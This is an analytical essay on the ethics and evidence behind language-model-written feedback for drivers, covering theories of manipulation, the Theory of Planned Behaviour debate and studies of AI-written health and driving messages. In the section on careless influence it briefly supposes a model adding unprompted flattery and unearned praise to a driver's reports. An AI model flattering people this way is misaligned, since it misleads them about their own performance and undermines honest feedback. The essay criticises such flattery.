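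The careless-influence account does help with language models, because they can influence people in ways that nobody planned. In *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), Klenk asks how to judge influence that arises without any identifiable human intention. If a model adds flattery to a driver's reports without being prompted to, no one is at fault on Wilkinson's account, since nobody meant to flatter the driver. On the careless-influence account, the designer becomes responsible once he notices the flattery and keeps it because the braking figures look good.

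In 2021 Klenk also doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most couldn't understand causes. Current models explain causes and reasons fluently, so that doubt no longer has much force. But a model that can explain why gentle braking is safer may still choose its sentences by some other standard, such as how much a reader will like them.

### Praise with no one behind it

When a driving instructor tells a nervous pupil "I was worried about you at that junction", the pupil learns about both the junction and the instructor. A model that writes the same sentence wasn't worried. The objection is that the model's praise and concern misrepresent it, even if everything it reports about the junction is correct.

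This matters even if readers don't believe that a machine has feelings. *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) reviews studies showing that people apply ordinary social expectations to computers. In an early experiment, people rated a computer's performance higher in its presence than in its absence, much as they might soften their criticism of a colleague in the room. Klenk argues that generative AI encourages people to experience its output as if it came from someone, and that they may respond to apparent care without concluding that the system cares. Safe Drive Africa strengthens that impression by signing its Reports "Your Driving Safety Specialist Agent".

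Alberts and colleagues give an example that closely resembles feedback in a driving report: "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" A friend who said this would be teasing, but from an app it may come across as sarcastic or insincere, because the congratulations clearly don't depend on anything the person did. They also list flattery that seems patronising as a way of treating someone like a child.

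A defender could point to road signs that say "Please drive carefully". The council that put up the sign may be concerned about drivers, even though nobody imagines that the sign is. The developers of a driving app can also be sincere, and a model-written report can express their concern as long as it makes clear whose concern it is. Such a report could truthfully say "The team behind this app wants fewer people hurt on this road", but not "I'm so proud of you".

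This reply works for some supportive sentences, including many that express no first-person feeling. "You braked smoothly at the roundabout every day this week" is accurate praise whoever writes it. But Alberts and colleagues argue that sincerity isn't all that matters, and that a system should affirm people's autonomy, competence and self-worth in how it interacts with them, whatever anyone intended. A developer who sincerely cares about drivers can still send a bus driver with twenty years' experience a condescending message.

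### Three sentences from a report

The accounts agree on many cases, so the best way to compare them is with sentences on which they might differ. Suppose a driver braked hard four times at the Mill Road roundabout this week, exactly as often as last week, and his report could contain any of these:

> **Comparison:** "Eight in ten drivers get through the Mill Road roundabout without braking hard."

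> **Appeal:** "Someone's child could be crossing at Mill Road tomorrow. How would you feel if you stopped too late?"

> **Praise:** "Well done on another week of calm, careful driving!"

The comparison is true. The praise is unearned.

| How the account judges influence | Comparison | Appeal | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bypass his own judgement? | Acceptable as evidence | Acceptable if it reminds him of a real risk | Objectionable |
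| Is it hidden? | Acceptable unless the app hides how it chose the group | Acceptable, because the pressure is obvious | Manipulative if he believes it |
| Does it distort his beliefs or feelings? | Acceptable | Manipulative if it causes more fear than the risk justifies | Manipulative |
| Did the designer ignore whether it shows him a reason? | Depends on why the designer chose it | Depends on why the designer chose it | Manipulative, unless the designer thought it was true |
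| Does it treat him as a capable adult? | Acceptable if it doesn't shame him | Doubtful, because it presses on his guilt | Patronising |

The accounts differ most on the appeal about children. It resembles the father's guilt trip, but a driver can see that it is meant to upset him, so it is not manipulative on the hidden-influence account. On Noggle's account, whether it is manipulative depends on the roundabout. If there is a school beside it and children cross there every morning, some fear is appropriate, and the driver may not have been feeling enough. If it joins two dual carriageways with no pavement, the appeal is meant to frighten him about something that almost never happens. Bovens would probably accept the appeal near a school, because it makes a real reason more vivid. A designer can apply this distinction by letting the model mention children only where map data shows a school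 or crossing nearby.

The comparison is true, but the designer may have picked the group that made the driver look worst. The driver can't see the groups that the app rejected, so this would be hidden influence even though the figure is correct. On the careless-influence account, the designer's reason for choosing the group matters more than the choice itself. Comparing the driver with others at the same roundabout gives the driver a reason if the designer chose that group because its experience shows that a gentler approach is possible there. The same words are manipulative if the designer tested twenty comparisons and kept the most embarrassing one.

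The praise is wrong on nearly every account, though the accounts differ on what would excuse it. If the driver learned that the app praises everybody, the sentence would stop deceiving him, and there would be little left to object to on the hidden-influence account. On Klenk's account, the designer would still be at fault for sending it without caring whether it showed him anything. If the praise came from the model and nobody had noticed it, it wouldn't be manipulation at all on Wilkinson's account. In each case the sentence is false, which is enough reason to remove it. The philosophical dispute matters more for the other two, where checking the facts won't settle the question.

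### When influence may respect autonomy

People who defend some persuasion usually set conditions on it. The philosopher Yashar Saghai argues that an influence preserves freedom of choice if the person can easily resist it. They must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from acting on it, and nothing in the situation should seriously weaken those abilities. A weekly text is easy to resist when the driver reads it at home and can delete it. It is harder to resist if his manager gets a copy, because he may then lose shifts for ignoring the advice.

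Influence is also easier to justify when the person would endorse the reasons behind it. Bovens argues that when people lack knowledge, put things off, give in to temptation, or avoid an unpleasant subject, a nudge can help them do what they already think best. He finds nudges more worrying when people have considered the matter and disagree, or when the benefit goes to others. A nudge could help a driver who means to leave earlier but never does. Nudging him to brake more smoothly is more worrying if it mainly reduces his insurer's costs. Protecting pedestrians also benefits others, but preventing harm is a separate justification for it.

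Bovens also judges nudges by their long-term effects. He suggests that constant nudging may resemble a teacher who has to shout louder every year. People who rely on nudges may become less able to manage their own affairs, or they may come to like the new behaviour and keep it up unaided. He thinks only evidence can show which happens. A developer could test this by no longer sending reports to some drivers after six months and checking whether they still braked gently.

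The third condition is openness. Bovens imagines a sign beside the cafeteria food explaining that the healthy snacks come first to help customers lose weight, and admits that the sign might reduce the effect. A line explaining the aim of each driving report would serve the same purpose.

A message can meet these conditions and still be unacceptable. The unearned praise is easy to ignore, the driver may well endorse the goal of careful driving, and the app could disclose that it praises everyone. The praise would still be false and would teach him nothing about his braking. A designer therefore has to require accuracy separately and ask whether each sentence helps the driver judge for himself.

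### Facts first, advice on request

The critics' arguments lead some designers to a simpler policy, which is to report the facts and give advice only if the driver asks. A message might read:

> "Last week you drove 212 km and braked hard six times. Four of these were at the Mill Road roundabout between 7:50 and 8:10. Reply ADVICE if you'd like suggestions."

This avoids most of the problems above. The model doesn't claim to be proud or worried, and the driver can check every statement against his own memory. The app doesn't need a theory of what motivates him or guesses about his family. The policy treats him as competent to decide whether six is too many. If he asks how to stop braking late, he has made the goal his own, and the model can then argue quite firmly for a particular approach. The health professionals interviewed for GPTCoach were similarly reluctant to hand out solutions.

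The policy's main drawback is that drivers who most need advice may never ask for it. Someone who thinks six hard stops a week is normal will see no reason to reply. A safety agency also couldn't wait for a request before telling a driver not to drink before work, so most supporters of the policy would need an exception for serious danger. Many Nigerian drivers and officials in the Safe Drive Africa survey wanted education, which a count alone doesn't provide.

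Plain wording doesn't remove influence either. The message above mentions braking but leaves out speed, phone use and every junction where the driver slowed gently. Naming the roundabout suggests that the roundabout is the problem. "Hard" is a judgement based on a threshold that somebody chose, and reporting the braking implies that somebody thinks it matters. The designer could replace "braked hard" with the exact deceleration in metres per second squared, but few drivers would understand the figure. A full log of the week's driving would avoid selecting facts, but almost nobody would read it.

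Adding context brings back the same problem. To know whether six hard brakes is a lot, the driver needs last week's figure, other drivers' figures or a safety standard, and each could lead him to a different conclusion. Six is an improvement if he braked hard ten times the week before, but it looks careless if most drivers on his route do it twice.

So an informational message can still be a nudge, and on Klenk's account it can even be manipulative, if a designer picks each week's facts for their effect. Plain wording does remove the influence of tone, emotional appeals and apparent concern. This matters because the driver can then ask what the report left out without also having to resist a warm tone.

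Designers can limit the influence of selection by choosing the measures in advance. The report could give the same five measures in the same order every week, each beside the previous week's figure, and the designers could publish the rule they used to choose them. The system then couldn't open with the one figure that improved, as SaferDrive's report did, or pick the comparison most likely to embarrass a particular driver. The choice of measures would still direct attention, but in the same way for everyone, and any driver could object to the rule. Drivers could also pick their own measures from a list.

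A fixed report like this barely needs a language model, since a template could print it. The model becomes useful when the driver replies with a question, such as why he keeps braking hard at the same place. Its answer would have to select which reasons to give, so the designer would again have to decide how persuasive the model should be. But the driver would have chosen the subject, and he could ask for the other side of the argument.

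## Is the Theory of Planned Behaviour a sound basis for design?

The developers of Safe Drive Africa based their weekly Reports on the Theory of Planned Behaviour (TPB) because they wanted drivers to change. When judging that choice, it helps to separate whether a driver's attitude, subjective norm, perceived control and intention predict how he will drive next month from whether he will drive differently if a message changes one of them. These factors could predict his driving even if changing them had no effect on it.

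### How well the theory predicts behaviour

In most studies of the theory, researchers give people a questionnaire, wait, and then find out what they did. In 2011 Rosemary McEachan and three colleagues pooled 237 such tests of health behaviour from 206 articles. The theory's variables accounted for 19.3% of the variation in behaviour overall, 23.9% for exercise and 21.2% for diet. Intention was the strongest predictor of behaviour.

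Explaining 19.3% of the variation sounds better than it is, because variation here means squared distance from the average. Compared with guessing that everyone exercises the average amount, using the questionnaires makes the typical error only about a tenth smaller.

Many psychologists would still call that a good result. Mark Conner, one of the four researchers who pooled the 237 tests, describes the explained share as high in *Extending not retiring the theory of planned behaviour* (2014). He adds that the theory's variables generally still predict behaviour when researchers take past behaviour into account. For example, people who ran last month will probably run next month, but knowing their intentions improves the forecast.

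The theory predicted less well over longer periods, among people who weren't students, and when researchers measured behaviour instead of asking about it. A driving app is used under all three conditions, since a phone records the braking of commuters and bus drivers for months. Self-reports probably make the theory look more accurate than it is, because people who have told a researcher they intend to exercise don't like to admit that they didn't.

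*Theory of planned behaviour cognitions do not predict self-reported or objective physical activity* (Hardeman, Kinmonth and colleagues, 2011) reports a British study of 365 inactive adults aged 30 to 50 whose family history put them at risk of type 2 diabetes. The researchers measured activity both objectively and by self-report at the start, after six months and after a year. The theory's variables predicted neither how active people were nor how much their activity changed. The researchers suggest that the theory may not suit people at risk, or that the questions may not have matched the activity they measured. They also suspect that taking part in a trial with so much measuring made people more active without changing the beliefs they were asked about. A driving app also measures people constantly, so it might change how they drive without changing those beliefs.

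Psychologists call people who intend to act and then don't "inclined abstainers". The Nigerian company drivers who meant to keep to the speed limit but sped through most of the 50 km/h zone are a clear example. Conner replies that nobody should expect intentions to match actions perfectly, because questionnaires are imprecise and events intervene. He thinks the important question is whether the theory leaves out anything with a large effect.

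Habit probably influences braking, and several studies have found that habit strength predicts behaviour even after accounting for the theory's variables. A driver who has taken the same roundabout five hundred times doesn't form an intention about how to brake each morning, but he does decide when to leave home. The theory may therefore fit "leave ten minutes earlier" better than "brake gently".

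### The call to retire the theory

In 2014 three psychologists at Newcastle University, Falko Sniehotta, Justin Presseau and Vera Araújo-Soares, published an editorial calling for the theory to be retired. They criticised its weak prediction, but their main objection was that some of its claims are false, especially the claim that every other influence on behaviour works through its variables. Age, income, health and surroundings help predict people's measured exercise even after researchers account for the theory's variables. Beliefs also often predict behaviour beyond what intention explains, although in the theory they affect behaviour through intention.

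They also doubted that the TPB is a theory of behaviour *change*, since it doesn't explain how attitudes, norms or perceived control come to change. A defender of the theory can therefore blame the message when it fails. The psychologist Jane Ogden found in 2003 that researchers whose results contradicted the theory rarely questioned it and usually blamed their measurements. In *Retired or Not, the Theory of Planned Behaviour Will Always Be With Us*, Hagger (2015) likewise notes that researchers often find no link between subjective norm and intention but still report general support for the theory.

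The editorial's remaining complaint was about the experimental evidence, since only experiments can show whether changing a component of the theory changes behaviour. A 2002 review found 24 studies that had used the theory to design or evaluate an intervention, but they were too few and too weak to support a firm conclusion. In one experiment, the messages did not change the beliefs they targeted, and in another, the messages changed people's beliefs but not their behaviour.

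### Three messages about a university gym

Sniehotta (2009), in *An experimental test of the theory of planned behaviour*, first asked students in a pilot study what they believed about using their university's sports facilities. He then used their answers to write three persuasive messages, one about the consequences of going, one about what other people thought of it, and one about what made it easier or harder.

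He randomly assigned 579 students to receive or not receive each of the three messages. This 2×2×2 design gave eight groups, ranging from no messages to all three. It is efficient because every comparison uses all the students. To test the message about consequences, for example, he could compare everyone who received it with everyone who didn't, because the other two messages were spread evenly across both sides. He measured the theory's variables after the messages and used the facilities' records to count attendance over two months.

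| Subject of the message | What changed in the questionnaire | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of going | Attitude | No effect |
| What other people think | Subjective norm, attitude, perceived control and intention | No effect |
| What makes going easier or harder | Nothing | Increased |

The message about other people had every effect the theory predicts except getting people to the gym. The message about obstacles did get people to the gym, but with no detectable change in the variables that the theory says should have produced this effect.

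A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that, if the message contained a practical tip, such as a quieter time to go, students who already meant to go to the gym could have used it without feeling any more capable. That would fit the theory, which treats perceived control as only a stand-in for actual control. But the reply also illustrates Ogden's complaint, because a defender with enough freedom to appeal to things nobody measured can make the theory fit almost any result. One positive result out of three could also be due to chance, and one study of a gym is not enough evidence for choosing a message for drivers.

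The more useful lesson for designers is to measure behaviour as well as intentions. A developer who tested these three messages by asking students about their intentions would have picked the one about other people, which had no effect on attendance. CounselLLM's developers measured intentions and never checked what people ate. Developers of driving apps have less excuse for relying on intentions, because the phone already records braking.

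### Poor theory or poor use

Martin Hagger sent the editorial to ten leading researchers and published their replies together. He writes that by then just mentioning the theory drew groans at conferences, partly because the studies were so numerous, similar and easy to run.

Ajzen replied that the theory is alive and well. According to the summary in St Quinton (2016), *Planned behaviour*, he blames flawed applications for the ineffective interventions and says researchers can refute the theory by showing that one of its components has little effect. The second answer is weak because the theory lets the components' weights differ between behaviours. When subjective norm turns out not to matter for one behaviour, researchers treat this as a discovery about the behaviour. A study would count against the theory only if it found that none of the components matters. The study of adults at risk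 of diabetes found this, but even there the researchers could blame the questionnaire.

St Quinton largely agrees with Ajzen. He repeats an analogy from Gollwitzer and Oettingen's *From studying the determinants of action to analysing its regulation* (2015). Someone borrows a newly invented racing bike, rides it in the mountains and breaks it, and the owner is furious because he never built it for mountains. On this view, researchers applied a general account of decisions to everything from exercise to colonoscopy appointments and blamed it when an intervention failed, even though a theory that explains behaviour needn't contain techniques for changing it.

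Poor use of the theory excuses some failures more than others. Sniehotta took the first step in Ajzen's guide by asking students for their beliefs before writing anything. Safe Drive Africa's developers skipped that step, because their survey asked about the causes of unsafe driving in general. Defenders of the theory could therefore fairly say that nobody had tried it properly if the Reports turned out not to work, but the theory would also deserve little of the credit if they did.

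Neither side of the dispute thinks the theory can supply the wording of a message, which is the point that matters most for a prompt. The editorial criticises the theory for not explaining how to change a belief, St Quinton accepts that it may lack guidelines for doing so, and Ajzen's guide leaves the choice of method to the designer.

### Conner's extended version

Conner wants to keep the theory and extend it. He thinks its four variables have predicted a remarkable range of behaviours, and that the newer models the critics favour share many of those variables but have far less evidence. His main proposal is to split each component that influences intention into two. Ajzen's guide to writing questionnaires already includes questions about both parts, which a driving app could adapt.

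| Component | Two halves | Questions for a driver about braking gently |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Whether it is useful; whether it is pleasant | Does it save you money? Is it a nicer way to drive? |
| Subjective norm | What people approve of; what people do | Does your family want you to? Do drivers like you do it? |
| Perceived control | Confidence; whether it is up to you | Could you do it every morning? Or does the traffic decide? |

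McEachan, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors*, pooled studies to compare the two parts into which the approach divides each of attitude, norms and perceived control. Conner, a co-author, reported from this work before publication that people's confidence that they can do something predicts their behaviour better than their sense that it is up to them. He also reported that how pleasant people find a behaviour directly affects whether they do it, without first changing their intentions.

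These distinctions suggest messages that the original three components don't. Safe Drive Africa's Reports contain praise, warnings and advice, but never mention that a smooth trip is more comfortable to drive. Splitting subjective norm helps with the earlier problem that an app has no information about what a driver's sister thinks. It may well have data on how other drivers handle the same roundabout, so it can truthfully describe what people do even when it can't truthfully say what they approve of.

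Feedback about confidence needs more care. The result comes from comparing people's answers across many health behaviours, and it doesn't justify encouraging a driver to feel more confident when a hedge blocks his view.

Conner also reports that intentions seem to predict changes in health behaviour less well among poorer people, and the editorial describes the theory as most successful with the young, fit and affluent. A bus driver paid by the trip may intend to drive gently as sincerely as a commuter does, but have far less freedom to do it. Strengthening his intention would make him feel bad about failing to act on it.

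The editorial argues that researchers have extended the theory beyond recognition, and that each addition brings credit to a model that was inadequate without it. That objection matters for the history of psychology, but a designer deciding what to ask drivers can use the longer list of variables, whatever it is called.

### What interventions based on the theory have achieved

Single experiments are not very reliable, so researchers have also pooled results from interventions that used the theory. They report an effect size (d), which is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A d of about 0.2 is called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

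Steinmetz and colleagues (2016), in *How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions Based on the Theory of Planned Behavior?*, combined 123 interventions from 82 papers in a variety of fields. The average effect on behaviour was 0.50 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical participant did better than about 69% of the people in the comparison groups. Effects on the theory's own variables ranged from 0.14 to 0.68. Interventions in public places and with groups were more effective than others, which is discouraging for an app that sends private messages to individual drivers.

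McDermott and colleagues (2016) pooled 25 reports and found an effect of 0.64 on intentions and 0.41 on behaviour, which again shows the gap between the two. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran studied this gap directly by collecting experiments that had changed people's intentions and checking how much behaviour changed. According to Conner, behaviour changed substantially, but less than the correlations between intention and behaviour would suggest. So intention is worth changing, but correlational studies overstate how much behaviour will change as a result.

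McDermott and colleagues also found that giving general information about the consequences of a behaviour was associated with stronger intentions. None of the techniques they examined was associated with significantly better behaviour, and giving people feedback on their performance, as a driving report does, was associated with significantly worse results.

That finding should worry anyone building such an app, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared whole interventions that included feedback with others that didn't, and nobody had assigned the feedback at random. Perhaps designers add feedback when a habit is hard to change. With 25 reports and many techniques to check, one or two techniques will probably stand out by chance. The result also shows only that interventions with feedback did less well than those without it, not that people who got feedback ended up worse than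 people who got nothing. It is a good reason to test feedback against no feedback instead of assuming that it helps.

The averages of 0.50 and 0.41 show that people who set out to apply the theory often produce something useful, but not that the theory is the reason. Someone who follows Ajzen's guide interviews the audience, defines one specific behaviour and tests the draft, and an intervention made with that much care might work under any theory. Etika's speed awareness course reduced speeding without much changing the variables it was built on. To credit the theory, researchers have to show that the intervention changed people's beliefs and that this change accounts for what they did next. Sniehotta tested this and found that the change in beliefs did not account for people's behaviour.

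There is also little evidence that the TPB works better than other theories. McDermott and colleagues sorted techniques by the theory they matched. Those that matched Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory, which emphasises confidence and learning from others' example, had a bigger effect on intentions than those that matched the TPB (0.83 against 0.56). The difference in their effects on behaviour was too small to be reliable (0.35 against 0.23).

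### A problem with the scores

A designer can't rely on the theory's arithmetic to pick the belief a message should address. The choice of scale, which could turn a driver's attitude from unfavourable to favourable, can also change which of his beliefs counts for more. Ajzen's questionnaire guide has people rate belief strength and outcome value from 1 to 7 but doesn't say which numbers to use when multiplying. Suppose a driver is certain that gentle braking saves fuel but barely cares about that, and half believes that it keeps his passengers safer, which matters more to him. Whether the fuel belief or the safety belief counts for more can depend on the numbers used.

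| Belief | Strength (1 to 7) | Value | Product | Product if strength runs from −3 to +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It saves fuel | 7 | +1 | 7 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| It keeps passengers safer | 4 | +2 | 8 | 0 × 2 = 0 |

On the 1 to 7 scale, his belief about passengers counts for more than his belief about fuel, but subtracting 4 from each strength, which only relabels his answers, makes the belief about fuel count for more.

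This happens because (b − 4)e = be − 4e, where b is strength and e is value, so relabelling subtracts four times the value of each outcome. People value outcomes differently, so the amount subtracted varies from person to person. This can change the ranking of drivers by attitude and the correlation between attitude and anything else. Hardeman, Prevost and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing multiplicative measures of beliefs in the theory of planned behaviour*, warn of this and recommend testing the multiplicative model before relying on it. O'Sullivan, McGee and Keegan (2008), in *Comparing solutions to the 'expectancy-value muddle' in the theory of planned behaviour*, go further and call the results of the recommended method statistically uninterpretable. One of the two alternatives they compare is to analyse each belief separately, without multiplying.

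Some results are the same on either scale for belief strength. If a message completely convinces the driver that gentle braking keeps passengers safer, the strength of that belief rises from 4 to 7 and the product rises by 6 on both scales, because the scales differ only by a constant. But if the message instead makes him care more about his passengers, so that the value rises from +2 to +3, the product rises by 4 on one scale and not at all on the other. A designer can therefore use the scores to compare messages that aim to convince people of facts, as long as the scale for values stays fixed, but not to choose between convincing a driver and making him care more.

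### A checklist or a causal model

Hagger concluded in 2015 that the theory had become a framework, a starting point for newer models. He borrowed a comparison with Newton's laws, which engineers still use although physicists have replaced them. The comparison is generous, because engineers know when Newton's laws break down and by how much, and nobody can give a comparable figure for the TPB's predictions about a driver approaching a roundabout.

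The theory is useful, though, as a checklist for someone writing a prompt. A designer can use it to remember to ask what drivers like and dislike about braking gently, who would care, what other drivers do and what gets in the way. A designer who had never heard of it might send everybody a message about fuel. Ajzen's open questions are easy to ask, and the answers can go straight into the prompt, for example that this driver worries about being late and that other cars cut in when he leaves a gap. The checklist is useful even if the theory is false, as long as these are sensible things to ask, and neither side in the dispute doubts that they are.

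Using the theory as a causal model requires stronger evidence than using it as a checklist for interviews. The designer would pick a target from regression weights, assume that a better attitude will lead to gentler braking, and count a rise in intention as success. The evidence for that causal chain is thin in general, and nobody has shown that it holds for braking. The Nigerian app's instruction to cover every part of the theory makes sense only if the theory is used this way, since an interview checklist gives no reason to mention all the answers in one letter.

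St Quinton sensibly limits the theory to people who aren't yet motivated, and recommends planning and other self-control skills for people who already are. By that rule, feedback should give a driver who sees nothing wrong with late braking a reason to change, but help one who has already said he wants to brake earlier make a plan for tomorrow morning's drive.

Language models can write the messages needed to test the theory properly, so the work of writing them is no longer an excuse for not doing so. Sniehotta had to write his three messages by hand. The developers of a driving app could put a reason, a true statement about other drivers and a practical tip on three separate lines of the prompt, switch each line on or off at random for each driver, and compare the braking records after two months. Every driver would count in all three comparisons. If the practical tip reduced hard braking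 and the other two lines had no effect, the developers could send a shorter message without those two.

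## Does AI-written feedback change what people do?

The easiest way to evaluate a message is to ask people what they think of it, and messages written by language models do very well on that measure. They do less well when researchers ask people what they intend to do after reading them. Evidence on what people actually do afterwards is scarcer and more mixed.

### What people think of the messages

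*Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* (Mantena, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes MHC-Coach, a model that writes short messages encouraging people to exercise. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,268 messages by human experts and on research about exercise and the heart. MHC-Coach's messages follow the stages-of-change model, as STOP's letters to smokers did. Two behavioural scientists, who didn't know who had written each message, rated the model's messages 4.4 out of 5 for likely effectiveness and the experts' messages 2.8.

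The researchers also asked 632 users of a heart-health app to choose between pairs of messages. The model's message was the choice of 68% when both messages suited the user's own stage and 85% when the messages were general.

Those percentages come from an unusual group, the roughly 1% of 62,616 invited people who responded. Half of the 632 respondents were in the "maintenance" stage, so they already exercised regularly, and only 37 had no plans to start. The researchers did not record whether the messages led to any exercise. STOP's tailored letters were more memorable than the standard ones but did not help more smokers to quit.

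*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines why people prefer a model's messages. Each day for four weeks, 54 people, mostly students, wrote a few lines about their situation, received one message about exercise and rated its helpfulness. Each message used one of four techniques: asking people to track their activity, describing the benefits of exercise, describing the costs of inactivity, or comparing them with others. In some cases the technique was picked by a bandit, a program that tries several options and gradually shifts towards those rated most helpful.

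| How the system produced the message | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Random technique, fixed text | 2.62 |
| Bandit picked the technique, fixed text | 2.76 |
| Model picked the technique and wrote the text | 3.79 |
| The same, with earlier messages and ratings in the prompt | 3.89 |
| Bandit picked the technique, model wrote the text | 3.79 |

Model-written text raised the rating by about a point, but the bandit made no significant difference. In interviews, people said they wanted the message to respond to what they had written. One person who had written at length and received a stock reply said, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." The fixed texts couldn't respond to what people wrote, which accounts for part of the one-point gap.

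*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the study's other paper, examined whether people became more motivated to exercise. The changes were small and noisy, and only 28 of the 54 participants completed the final questionnaire. A message can therefore seem much more helpful without having a clear effect on motivation.

### What people say they will do

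Researchers can measure intentions with a short questionnaire, and in the Theory of Planned Behaviour (TPB) intention is the main route to behaviour. *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting* (Chuan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the theory's measures to compare persuasive AI text with ordinary information. Its 440 American participants read answers to the 11 questions about clinical trials that hospitals and health organisations answer most often on their websites. Half read the original answers, and half read answers by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

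GPT-4o was instructed to answer with empathy in 50 words or fewer, with the goal of encouraging people to take part by giving positive evidence, addressing their concerns and emphasising what they could do. Its answers were easier to read than the originals (roughly US grade 7 instead of grade 11) and scored much higher on a measure of positive tone.

| Average change on a 7-point scale | GPT-4o answers | Original answers |
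|---|---|---|
| Belief that taking part has good results | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Judgement that taking part is a good thing | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Belief that people who matter to them would approve | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Belief that other people take part | +0.23 | +0.34 |
| Perceived behavioural control | +0.34 | +0.40 |

Taken together, the differences between the columns were not statistically significant (P = 0.14). The difference in the second row came closest to significance (P = 0.05). After reading, 35 people in the GPT-4o group (16%) moved from "no" or "don't know" to being willing to take part, compared with 40 in the other group (18%). More people in the GPT-4o group had been willing from the start. Among those who had not, 37% in the GPT-4o group and 36% in the other group became willing.

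Chuan and colleagues stress that GPT-4o improved attitudes more among people aged 65 or over, Black participants and people uncomfortable with uncertainty. The age result is based on 21 people, only seven of whom read the original answers. The researchers also checked many characteristics, so a few were likely to look important by chance.

In an experiment on saving water and energy, students intended to save slightly more when their feedback included advice from a language model. Li, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Potential of large language model-powered nudges*, showed students at a Beijing university imaginary feedback and analysed 1,416 responses. Average intention to save was 3.63 out of 5 with no feedback, 3.79 with usage figures and comparisons, and 3.93 when the feedback also included a model's tips and estimates of possible savings. The last average is about 8% higher than the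 first. The paper's summary gives an increase of 18%, but that is the largest estimated for any one student. The model's version also had more content, so the extra 0.14 points could have come from having any tips, rather than from a model writing them.

Chatbots can also improve people's plans without making people more determined to follow them. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, had 543 people set a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning a programming language, with one of five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions. The others guided people step by step, and some added suggestions, comments on the draft goal, or both. Guidance helped people write more specific goals and better plans for when and how to act, and comments helped more. Suggestions made no difference to the main measures.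 None of the chatbots made people more committed to their goals or more determined to follow their plans.

Feedback that doesn't increase intention may have failed or succeeded, because a better plan might work without any increase. In Sniehotta's gym experiment, the message about obstacles raised attendance but not intentions. Schimpf and colleagues didn't follow people up to see whether they pursued their goals, so their results can't show whether the feedback worked.

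### Driving before and after the reports

The Aberdeen researchers did record behaviour. Thompson and colleagues report field studies of both apps, each comparing drivers with their own earlier driving.

| | Safe Drive Africa, Nigeria | DRIVINGBEACON, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 54 | 30 |
| Length | About 25 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Events counted | Harsh braking, harsh acceleration, swerving | Speeding, phone use, harsh braking, harsh acceleration |
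| Events per km before feedback | 1.44 | 0.4275 |
| Events per km during feedback | 1.16 | 0.2270 |
| Events per km after feedback stopped | Not measured | 0.1493 |

In Nigeria the rate fell by 19%, and 43 of the 54 drivers improved. If each driver had been equally likely to improve or get worse, a result that lopsided would happen in about 1 in 100,000 studies, so luck isn't a plausible explanation. The UK rate fell by 47% while drivers were receiving reports and by a further 34% in the three weeks after the reports stopped. The apps count different events, so comparing these figures wouldn't show which app works better.

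The outcome measure in the Nigerian study leaves out drink-driving, because the researchers excluded the app's estimates of alcohol use. The reports pay a lot of attention to alcohol, and drink-driving is probably the most dangerous behaviour they cover, so the study provides no evidence about their most important advice.

Thompson and colleagues also found practically no relationship between how many trips drivers made with the app and how much they improved (r = −0.07). This counts against the idea that each extra message adds something, although a study of 54 drivers would probably miss a correlation weaker than about 0.37. The study covered 802 trips, or about 15 per driver, which can only be a small part of a bus or taxi driver's work over half a year.

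Drivers with similar averages also changed in very different ways. The researchers called a trip bad if its rate of unsafe events was higher than on three-quarters of that driver's trips before the feedback, so a driver who hadn't changed would have a bad trip about a quarter of the time. Some drivers improved steadily and had no bad trips, while others relapsed repeatedly.

### What else could explain the improvement

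A before-and-after study gives the feedback credit for everything that changed while people were receiving it.

The drivers knew an app was recording them, and each report reminded them of it. People often behave better when they think they are being monitored. The recording started before the reports did, but drivers can forget about an app that sends them nothing. If the reminder caused the improvement, a bare count of events would have worked as well as praise and advice.

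Drivers also learn what the system counts. A driver who starts fixing the phone firmly in a holder might register fewer false events without driving any differently.

Driving conditions also change during a study. A 25-week study can run from a dry season into a rainy one. Fuel prices, roadworks and school holidays affect how people drive, and a driver who happens to make more motorway trips will brake less per kilometre.

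In the UK study, Thompson and colleagues interpret the low rate after the reports stopped as a sign that the improvement lasted, at least briefly. It could also mean that the rate was falling for some other reason. If the reports had no effect and the rate fell by a steady 12% a week from the first day, then, given the average for the first four weeks, it would have averaged about 0.24 during the reports and 0.14 afterwards. These are close to the actual figures of 0.23 and 0.15.

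The weekly figures for the first four weeks could help show which explanation is right. If the rate was falling steadily, it would have dropped by about 30% between the first week and the fourth, before anyone had received a report. A flat rate followed by a drop when the reports began would be much better evidence that the reports worked. Thompson and colleagues give only one average for each phase. They write that the feedback was "associated with" safer driving, not that it caused it.

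Thompson and colleagues cite a large randomised experiment from 2026 in which weekly feedback of the kind insurers use, combined with incentives, reduced several kinds of risky driving. The experiment doesn't show whether words alone would work, or whether a model's phrasing matters.

### Studies with a comparison group

Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) built their earlier chatbot, GPTCoach, into a full exercise app. In *Bloom*, they randomly gave 54 people either that app or a version without the language model. Both versions had goals, weekly plans, activity tracking, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as people exercised.

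Four weeks later, people with the language model enjoyed exercise more, believed more strongly that it was good for them, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. They had also spent more than five times as long in the app, but they hadn't exercised more than the other group. Across both groups, the share of people getting the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. If the researchers had tested only the full app, they could have credited the AI coach with that increase.

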